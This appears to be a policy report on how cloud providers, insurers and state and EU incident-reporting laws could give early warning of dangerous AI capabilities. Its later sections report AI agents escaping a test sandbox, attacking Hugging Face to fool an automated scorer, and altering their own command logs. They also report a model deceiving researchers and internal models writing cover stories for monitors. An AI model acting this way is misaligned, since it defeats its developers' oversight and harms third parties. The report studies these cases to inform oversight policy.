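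These methods would be most useful to an inspector who distrusts the operator, or to someone looking for an unknown developer. OpenAI's cloud providers already know that it trains models, but they can't tell from power use and network traffic whether its latest model can break into other people's systems.

### How many chips make 10²⁶ operations

A provider can estimate from its invoices whether a customer could have passed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations:

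operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Take Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Assume that it averages 34% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then performs

10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹

operations, so the run needs about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 for the same length and utilisation. At the peak speed assumed here, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so their figure looks too high. Newer chips are faster, and a customer would need fewer of them.

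| Length of the run | H100 chips for 10²⁶ operations | H100 chips for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 113,000 | 11,300 |
| 90 days | 38,000 | 3,800 |
| 180 days | 19,000 | 1,900 |

The result is only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model, because the customer may have used the chips for several smaller runs or to serve its own users. A developer that rented 500,000 of these chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in a week whatever it did with them. A provider therefore learns little from the count about a known frontier developer, but an obscure company renting 38,000 chips for three months would stand out.

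A customer could also split a run among several providers, so each would see only part of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that providers pool their information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Even an exact count of training compute would be a poor guide to danger. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Epoch AI had already warned that the count was becoming less informative because developers now get more of a model's ability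 from methods such as distillation and training on synthetic data, which the rules for counting compute often leave out.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would cover more of the strong models, but a provider would then have to look into any customer with access to 3,800 chips for three months, and there must be many more such customers.

Developers have better measures of their own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI had published its own curve the month before and proposed that developers use such measurements to decide when to pause. A cloud provider can't see the loss because it depends on the customer's code and data.

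Providers may find dangerous use of a finished model even harder to spot. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that someone using a model to search for software flaws on a large scale would probably not stand out by their computing load.

### Why a provider might keep quiet

Developers entrust their most valuable secrets to cloud providers. If a developer learned that its provider had reported it, the developer could move a very large account to another provider. If the report was a false alarm, the provider would also have harmed a customer for nothing.

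Some providers have invested in the developers they serve, including Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and could lose money if a warning delayed a product. Amazon still reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, but its researchers found it by using the model, not by hosting it. When Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, no outside provider sees even the computing load.

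Cloud providers may be more useful after someone else has reported a danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could then tighten security, check their records and cut off a customer. A provider can switch off machines without understanding the model that runs on them, though one that part-owns the developer may do so only under a legal order.

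### The customer checks that never took effect

American proposals for cloud providers have mostly concerned foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Such rules are called "know your customer" rules, after similar ones for banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presents the draft rule as a defence against foreign hackers and the misuse of American services.

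According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the draft implemented a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The owner in the example would not have had to report the 38,000-chip cluster, but the developer would have had to report the training run.

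Critics said the identity checks would invade privacy, do little against hackers and make American providers less competitive. The rule apparently never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not finalised. Biden's order is now defunct. Even if the rule had taken effect, officials would have learned nothing from it about OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American customers.

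Congress has since focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that on 12 January the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to remote access. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and on 30 July Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

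The bill's supporters disagree about how much it would change. Senator McCormick's office (2025) says the department currently has no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model on rented American chips. Avellar and Grunewald think the department can already restrict cloud access by attaching conditions to chip exports or by controlling what US persons do. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank where Grunewald works, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

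US persons, including cloud providers, may already need a licence to provide services for training AI models if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in countries under a US arms embargo. Because this rule depends on what providers know, it gives them a reason not to ask how customers will use their services. For export sales, Commerce Department guidance tries to counter this incentive by telling companies to look into warning signs and not to "self-blind" by, for example, discouraging customers from discussing their plans.

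No American rule in force in mid-2026 seems to have required a cloud provider to report a domestic customer because its model might be dangerous.

### What an insurer can ask

An insurer can ask a developer about the things a cloud provider can't see, and the developer has a financial reason to answer truthfully. In most of the United States, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if the applicant misstated something important. English law broadly requires a business to volunteer any important fact that it knows or ought to know.

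Underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, ask companies that want cyber insurance about access controls, backups, past incidents and plans for responding to an attack. An underwriter considering an AI developer would also want to know what its models can do, how it tests them and who can stop a test. Applications for liability insurance commonly ask whether the company knows of anything that might lead to a claim, so a developer whose agents had broken into someone else's database would almost certainly have to disclose the break-in.

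Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, but let the policyholder secure cover by notifying the insurer of a problem before anyone sues. A developer with such a policy has a reason to tell its insurer about a break-in promptly, perhaps before telling the victim. So an insurer could, in principle, have learned of the Medicare breach before Services Australia did.

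Insurers learn most of what they know about a risk from claims, though, which come after the harm. Those claims may also go to an insurer other than the developer's. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cap their liability to customers at twelve months of fees and exclude indirect losses. Much of the cost of a failure therefore stays with the customer and its insurer. A victim that has no contract with the developer, such as a company whose systems a runaway agent broke into, would probably turn first to its own cyber insurer, which might pay for the repairs without learning whose model was responsible.

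Claims data are least helpful for disasters that have not happened. Suppose five developers each operate for five years without a catastrophe, giving an insurer 25 company-years of data. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each company is *p*, the chance of seeing none in that time is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 11%. The record is therefore consistent with both a negligible risk and a risk of one in nine every year, and an insurer can't set a sensible price across that range.

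CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, to supply the data insurers lack. Reports of near-misses would help most, since near-misses are far more common than disasters.

### Insurers withdraw from AI risks

Until recently, many insurance policies covered AI losses by accident. The law firm Fenwick uses the term "silent AI" cover for cyber or technology policies that included these losses because nobody had thought to mention them. According to S&P Global, the chief executive of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, thinks many insurers don't realise they could face claims over injuries linked to chatbots.

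Insurers that do realise they are covering AI risks have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced exclusions for generative AI at insurers' request, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions became available in January 2026. By July, more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a business may have no policy that covers a given loss.

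Exclusions are bad for early warning because an insurer that won't pay for AI losses has no reason to investigate them. Exclusions could still help if they lead businesses to specialist insurers that do investigate. Armilla assesses AI systems before insuring them, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. But such insurers mostly serve businesses that use AI or build products on it. An audit of a customer-service agent might reveal that it invents refund policies, but would be very unlikely to reveal that the underlying model can help make a biological weapon.

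Frontier developers can buy some insurance for AI risks, but apparently far too little to cover a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage, and a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a copyright case with authors.

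Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the same newspaper that insurers could absorb one company's AI failure, but not a flaw in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Insurers rely on their clients' losses being mostly independent, but clients that use the same model can all suffer losses from the same flaw.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some people hope that insurers will nevertheless make AI companies safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should promote good practice among their clients instead of excluding AI from coverage. An insurer can charge careless clients more, require particular safeguards, and refuse to cover anyone who won't accept an inspection. It can do all this without a new law, and it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

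Cyber insurers have had mixed success in improving their clients' security. When ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers began to insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They sometimes enforced these terms. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that it had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. But MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped. Competition is part of the reason, since insurers that ask awkward questions can lose clients to less demanding rivals.

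Cyber insurers can learn which safeguards work because they have thousands of clients and frequent claims. An insurer of frontier developers would lack that evidence because there are only a handful of such developers. It would also lack a simple safeguard to check for, since nobody has found an equivalent of multi-factor authentication for them.

An insurer also has no financial interest in preventing losses above the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $100 million, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, the safeguard prevents $10 million of harm a year but saves the insurer only $100,000. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, it is well worth having, but the insurer has no financial reason to demand it.

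An insurer also can't easily force a large developer to do anything. SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and one with billions in revenue can manage without a $300 million policy. By contrast, the Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, while capping their total liability. CSIS suggests a similar federal backstop for AI losses too large for the private market. If Congress also required private insurance, an insurer could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it, which would give the developer a strong reason to let inspectors in. But the backstop would leave insurers with even less to lose from the largest disasters.

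An insurer that discovered a dangerous capability would probably not tell the government. Insurers normally treat what clients disclose as confidential, and a report could set off lawsuits that the insurer would have to pay for. Clients are also guarded about what they tell insurers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put their findings in writing, in case the victims of a breach obtain them in court, and sometimes withhold reports from the client's own insurer.

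## When must a developer report to a government?

Since 1 January 2026, frontier developers have had to report "critical safety incidents" to a California state agency. The European Union has a similar rule for "serious incidents", and rules in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These duties are narrow. California officials concluded that even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside their state's law.

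### What a company gains by keeping quiet

Announcing a capability can be good for business. When OpenAI warned the public in August 2026 that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking, it was also telling customers and investors that it had a very strong model. Admitting an incident, however, invites lawsuits, new regulation and lost trust. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than companies that don't.

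Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer found no incidents, is hiding some, or never looked. In theory, if they knew that every developer had searched thoroughly, they would take silence as an admission, and developers with a clean record would hurry to prove it. Without that knowledge, disclosures by some developers can make the silent ones look safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of developers had a serious incident last year and half of those disclosed it. The chance that a silent developer had one is then 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 18%, down from 30% before the disclosures.

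A developer can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems. If Anthropic hadn't searched its old test runs in July, it would have had no break-ins to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that a rule requiring companies to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, with no minimum standard for the assessment, gives companies an incentive to do a poor one or none.

A developer that stays silent also takes a risk, because a victim, a journalist or an employee may tell the story first, as happened to OpenAI with the German wiki. But this is much less likely when the sign is a test result that only a few employees have seen.

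### What the laws require

California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The reporting rules of New York's RAISE Act are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and its definitions and penalties are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act creates the duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives the details.

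| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | The same | The same | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from having good reason to believe it | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
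| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description | Under the code, also the chain of events, the cause and the response |
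| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Internal deployment | Covers incidents; large developers also send summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | The same | Unclear if the model never reaches the EU market |

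In Illinois, the duty to report incidents appears to begin when the act takes effect. The act delays the safety frameworks and audits until 2028, but its section on incidents has no such delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and count only incidents involving models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, so these states would probably not require it to report an incident involving one of those models, however serious. California encourages companies to report such incidents but does not require it. The EU's reporting duty covers more models because the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

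When the reporting period starts matters more than how many days it lasts. In California it starts when a company discovers an incident, but the law doesn't define discovery, so a company could spend weeks deciding whether what it had found was a critical safety incident before the period starts. In New York and Illinois it starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred.

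OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach was reportable and documenting it counts as discovery, California's deadline would have been 27 August. New York's would have been 15 August, had its law been in force. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. None of the three state laws would have required that email, because they make developers report to officials, not to victims.

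No state law requires a developer to search its old records for incidents, as Anthropic did. The closest requirement is in California, where a large developer's published safety framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that commitments in a framework are legally binding. A company that promised regular searches would therefore have to carry them out, but companies decide what to promise.

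The summaries of risks from internal use have a similar weakness. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Its framework has to cover this risk, but the law sets no minimum standard for an assessment. This is close to the perverse incentive that Arnold and Llerena describe.

In all three states, only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for failing to report an incident. California's maximum fine is about $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million.

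A frightening test result is not an incident under any of these laws. OpenAI's early evidence about Astra might have reached California in a quarterly summary, or in the report that a developer must publish when it releases a model. The EU's code goes somewhat further, because signatories normally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market. In either case, the company's staff may have been using the model for months before the report arrives.

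### Was the Hugging Face break-in a critical safety incident?

The state laws have four categories of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **A catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage) comes about and causes harm.
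- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Hugging Face may have lost some business, but any fall in the value of its shares wouldn't count, because the laws exclude lost equity from property damage.

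That leaves deception, and every part of the definition has to be met at once.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and the public didn't yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception has since grown stronger. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and that some had altered the record of their own commands.

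**Did the agents do it to subvert controls or monitoring?** They got around OpenAI's block on internet access and took over its package store, which looks like subverting controls. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier isn't deception, that a test scorer isn't a safety control, and that, according to OpenAI, the tampering it observed never affected the logs its monitors read.

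**Was it outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?** The break-in happened during an evaluation, but apparently not one designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws in a controlled setting. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody designed it to find out whether a model would deceive its developer or attack a real company. The agents' message board began during a training run in May, outside any evaluation.

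**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. The ability to hack without supervision does increase risk, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in that causes limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties.

There is a reasonable case on the other side, because the definition requires the deception to demonstrate a higher *risk* of catastrophe, which is possible even when there is little damage. The dangers listed in California's law include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. About 700 agents took part in an attack that nobody had asked for, after OpenAI had already shut down their message board once. Someone learning this for the first time could well conclude that a much worse attack was more likely than they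 had thought. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its stated purposes, one of which is to let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

The trouble is that a company's lawyers don't have to win every point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see an 80% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that it would find an attempt to subvert controls or monitoring, a 90% chance that it would find the evaluation exception irrelevant, and a 40% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If the four questions are independent, the chance that the company had to report is

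0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.20.

The company would probably win on only one of the four points, yet there is an 80% chance that the law doesn't require it to report. Even if the state were certain to find out and sue, the expected fine would be at most $200,000.

California sided with the company, saying that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A court could disagree, but only the Attorney General can sue for a fine under the law's reporting rules, so the state's interpretation decides the matter in practice.

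State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original draft. Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, which describes the break-in well. But the bill covered such an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument under SB 1047.

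Late amendments narrowed SB 53 by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The final text also defines critical safety incidents inconsistently, perhaps because of a drafting oversight. Its whistleblower section includes a theft of weights that damages property, but its reporting section requires death or bodily injury. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the law could protect an employee who reported the incident without requiring her employer to report it, unless the losses passed $1 billion.

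The table applies California's definition to some other signs from 2026, assuming the models were above the 10²⁶ threshold. These are readings of the statute and not official decisions.

| Sign | Would the company have to report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking | No | It is a test result |
| The Medicare breach | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI |
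| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably not | A misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the models didn't need to deceive anyone to get out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra trying to deceive researchers | Probably not | OpenAI was testing how honestly it reported its own actions |
| The agents' takeover of the German wiki | Unclear | They got round OpenAI's restrictions, but the increase in catastrophic risk is hard to show |
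| Internal models that write a "cover story" for their monitors | Possibly | They deceive the developer's monitoring, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it |

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the most awkward for the law because the findings were serious enough for OpenAI to cancel a product, but the exception for evaluations probably means that it didn't have to tell the state. The exception has a good reason. Without it, researchers who deliberately provoke deception to study it would constantly have to file reports, and some companies might stop doing the research. A narrower exception could excuse routine results and still require a report when a result leads a company to withdraw a model.

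### What California did after the break-in

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a stronger law. In August 2026 the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A company can sincerely want a law that makes it disclose more, because if every developer has to report, the first to come forward no longer suffers alone. But OpenAI could report its own incidents without an amendment. When Chen's story appeared on 22 August, OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach and had not yet told the Australian agency.

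Newsom responded in September with an executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order brought together experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and advise how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

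The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By the state's own reading, OpenAI never had to report the incident. The lawsuit could produce far more information than a report would have, because a plaintiff can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But it may also discourage other developers from reporting incidents voluntarily, since they now know that the state may sue over what they admit.

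Two days after the lawsuit, the governor's office published the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
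- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The shutdown power in the headline of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) would depend on the proposal about reporting. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended, so it couldn't have told the state in time to stop it, however willing it was to comply. The state might have had a chance to stop the attack if OpenAI had been required to report the message board in May or the network scanning in June.

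Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill when he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How much should companies have to report?

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the present laws require a company to judge whether an incident was deceptive, and how much it increased the risk of catastrophe, before anyone has investigated it. Officials want the report partly to find those things out. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, such as something unexpected, evidence of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security measures. The message board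 might have qualified as unexpected, and the June scanning as a security failure.

They also think the reports contain too little information. California requires little more than a date and a short statement. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July probably contained more than a legally sufficient report would have. To judge how worrying the break-in was, an official would also want to know how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what the agents' instructions were, which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. The last answer would have been the most revealing, but the public did not get it until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to write more detailed rules. New York's law already gives its office some of this power by letting it consider extra reporting requirements,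 including for information after an incident.

A wider duty would cost companies more and could send officials too many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that only the most severe incidents need a rapid report. For other incidents, a company could send a brief notice while it deals with the problem and give details later, or it could include the incident in a periodic report. Letting companies combine and anonymise some reports would also avoid penalising those that search hardest for problems.

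Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that because AI changes quickly, governments may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials a basis for checking it. They think this should produce the knowledge needed for better rules later. They agree that California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

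Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One of the writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, since people with the expertise to write one are in demand, but its intended readers should know about them.

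Verification is the weak part of "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The wiki incident supports this objection, since outside researchers and reporters revealed it. Illinois's law will require annual independent audits from 2028, but these will check compliance with its section on frameworks and public reports, not its separate section on incident reporting.

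People disagree about how burdensome it is to comply with several state laws at once. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because their definitions and thresholds are so similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats the three laws together, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard, partly because it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

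The extra burden looks small, at least for incident reports, because a company that can answer four short questions within 72 hours can send the same answers to all three states. Fees, ownership statements and Illinois's audits will probably cost much more. A stronger argument against separate state laws is that each state would need its own specialists to understand the reports it receives, and all three may have too few.

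### What federal law requires

No federal law in force in December 2026 seems to require a developer to tell the government about a dangerous capability or an incident like the break-in. The White House Accord is voluntary, and its auditors report their findings to the companies' own boards.

President Biden's October 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in that order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the states did not copy the order's most useful feature for early warning, which was that companies had to report their test results even if nothing had gone wrong. Under that rule,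 OpenAI might have had to report its evidence about Astra. However, the order depended heavily on tests that the companies ran themselves, which gave them some reason to test less.

Congress has considered going further than the states. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill has four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm, and it would create a public register of large frontier developers. The Great American AI Act would give developers 15 days to report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the state laws are serving as a model for federal legislation, along with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Neither federal proposal appears to have become law.

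A federal law could also change what the states receive. All three states let a company comply by following a federal reporting standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter, and Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government, but California and Illinois could accept a standard under which they receive no reports. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secret defence contract might keep some incidents from the state.

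### Have any reports become public?

No incident report filed under SB 53 appears to have become public. New York and Illinois can't have received any reports under their own laws, which haven't taken effect. The public doesn't know how many reports California has received, or whether OpenAI voluntarily filed one about the break-in.

The secrecy is deliberate. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and even state legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report might describe a security hole that the company hasn't closed, and companies would write less candidly if competitors could read their reports. These reasons apply less strongly to the number of reports, or to the details of an incident long after the company has fixed the problem.

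The European Commission received an incident report about the German wiki. This is some evidence that Europe's broader definition catches incidents that American definitions may miss, though OpenAI may have reported it only as a precaution.

From 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, but it will be difficult to hide which company was involved when so few train frontier models. A sentence about hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI. To protect the company, officials might have to describe the incident so vaguely that nobody could learn from it. California's first summary may not mention the break-in, since the state doesn't consider it a critical safety incident.

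## Where does a report go, and who can act on it?

An incident report under SB 53 goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents there. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it can't order a developer to do anything.

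### Who receives warnings in December 2026

The New York and Illinois bodies in the table start receiving reports on 1 January 2027.

| Recipient | What may reach it | Can it judge a report? | Whom it may tell | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Doubtful | State and federal officials | Nothing; the Attorney General can sue |
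| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | Unproven | Officials, not the public | Little, though it can consider extra reporting rules |
| Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | The same | Doubtful | Officials, with tighter limits for the summaries | Nothing directly; the Attorney General can sue |
| European AI Office | Serious incidents, risk reports on new models | Probably; it had more than 125 staff in 2025, not all of them technical | Member states, and other countries under confidentiality agreements | Documents, tests, and a model's withdrawal from the EU market |
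| CAISI (US) | Models and test results, by agreement | Yes | Other agencies | Nothing |
| AISI (UK) | The same | Yes | Other officials, and often the public | Nothing |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary warnings, unreleased models | Yes | Other agencies, and the public when it chooses | Formal powers over developers unclear |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Software flaws, cyberattacks | Yes, on cybersecurity | Companies and the public | Repairs to civilian federal systems |
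| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings from member companies | Through its members' experts | Members | Nothing |

The bodies that companies must report to are mostly not the ones that understand AI models best. Arnold and Llerena worry that a report may sit in a state agency with limited authority, leaving society with the burden of reporting and little benefit. They expect the federal government to take the lead when a danger concerns national security, and find it confusing that some states restrict sharing what they learn about internal use. A summary describing a model that deceived its developer could be valuable to CAISI but never be shared outside the Illinois office that received it.

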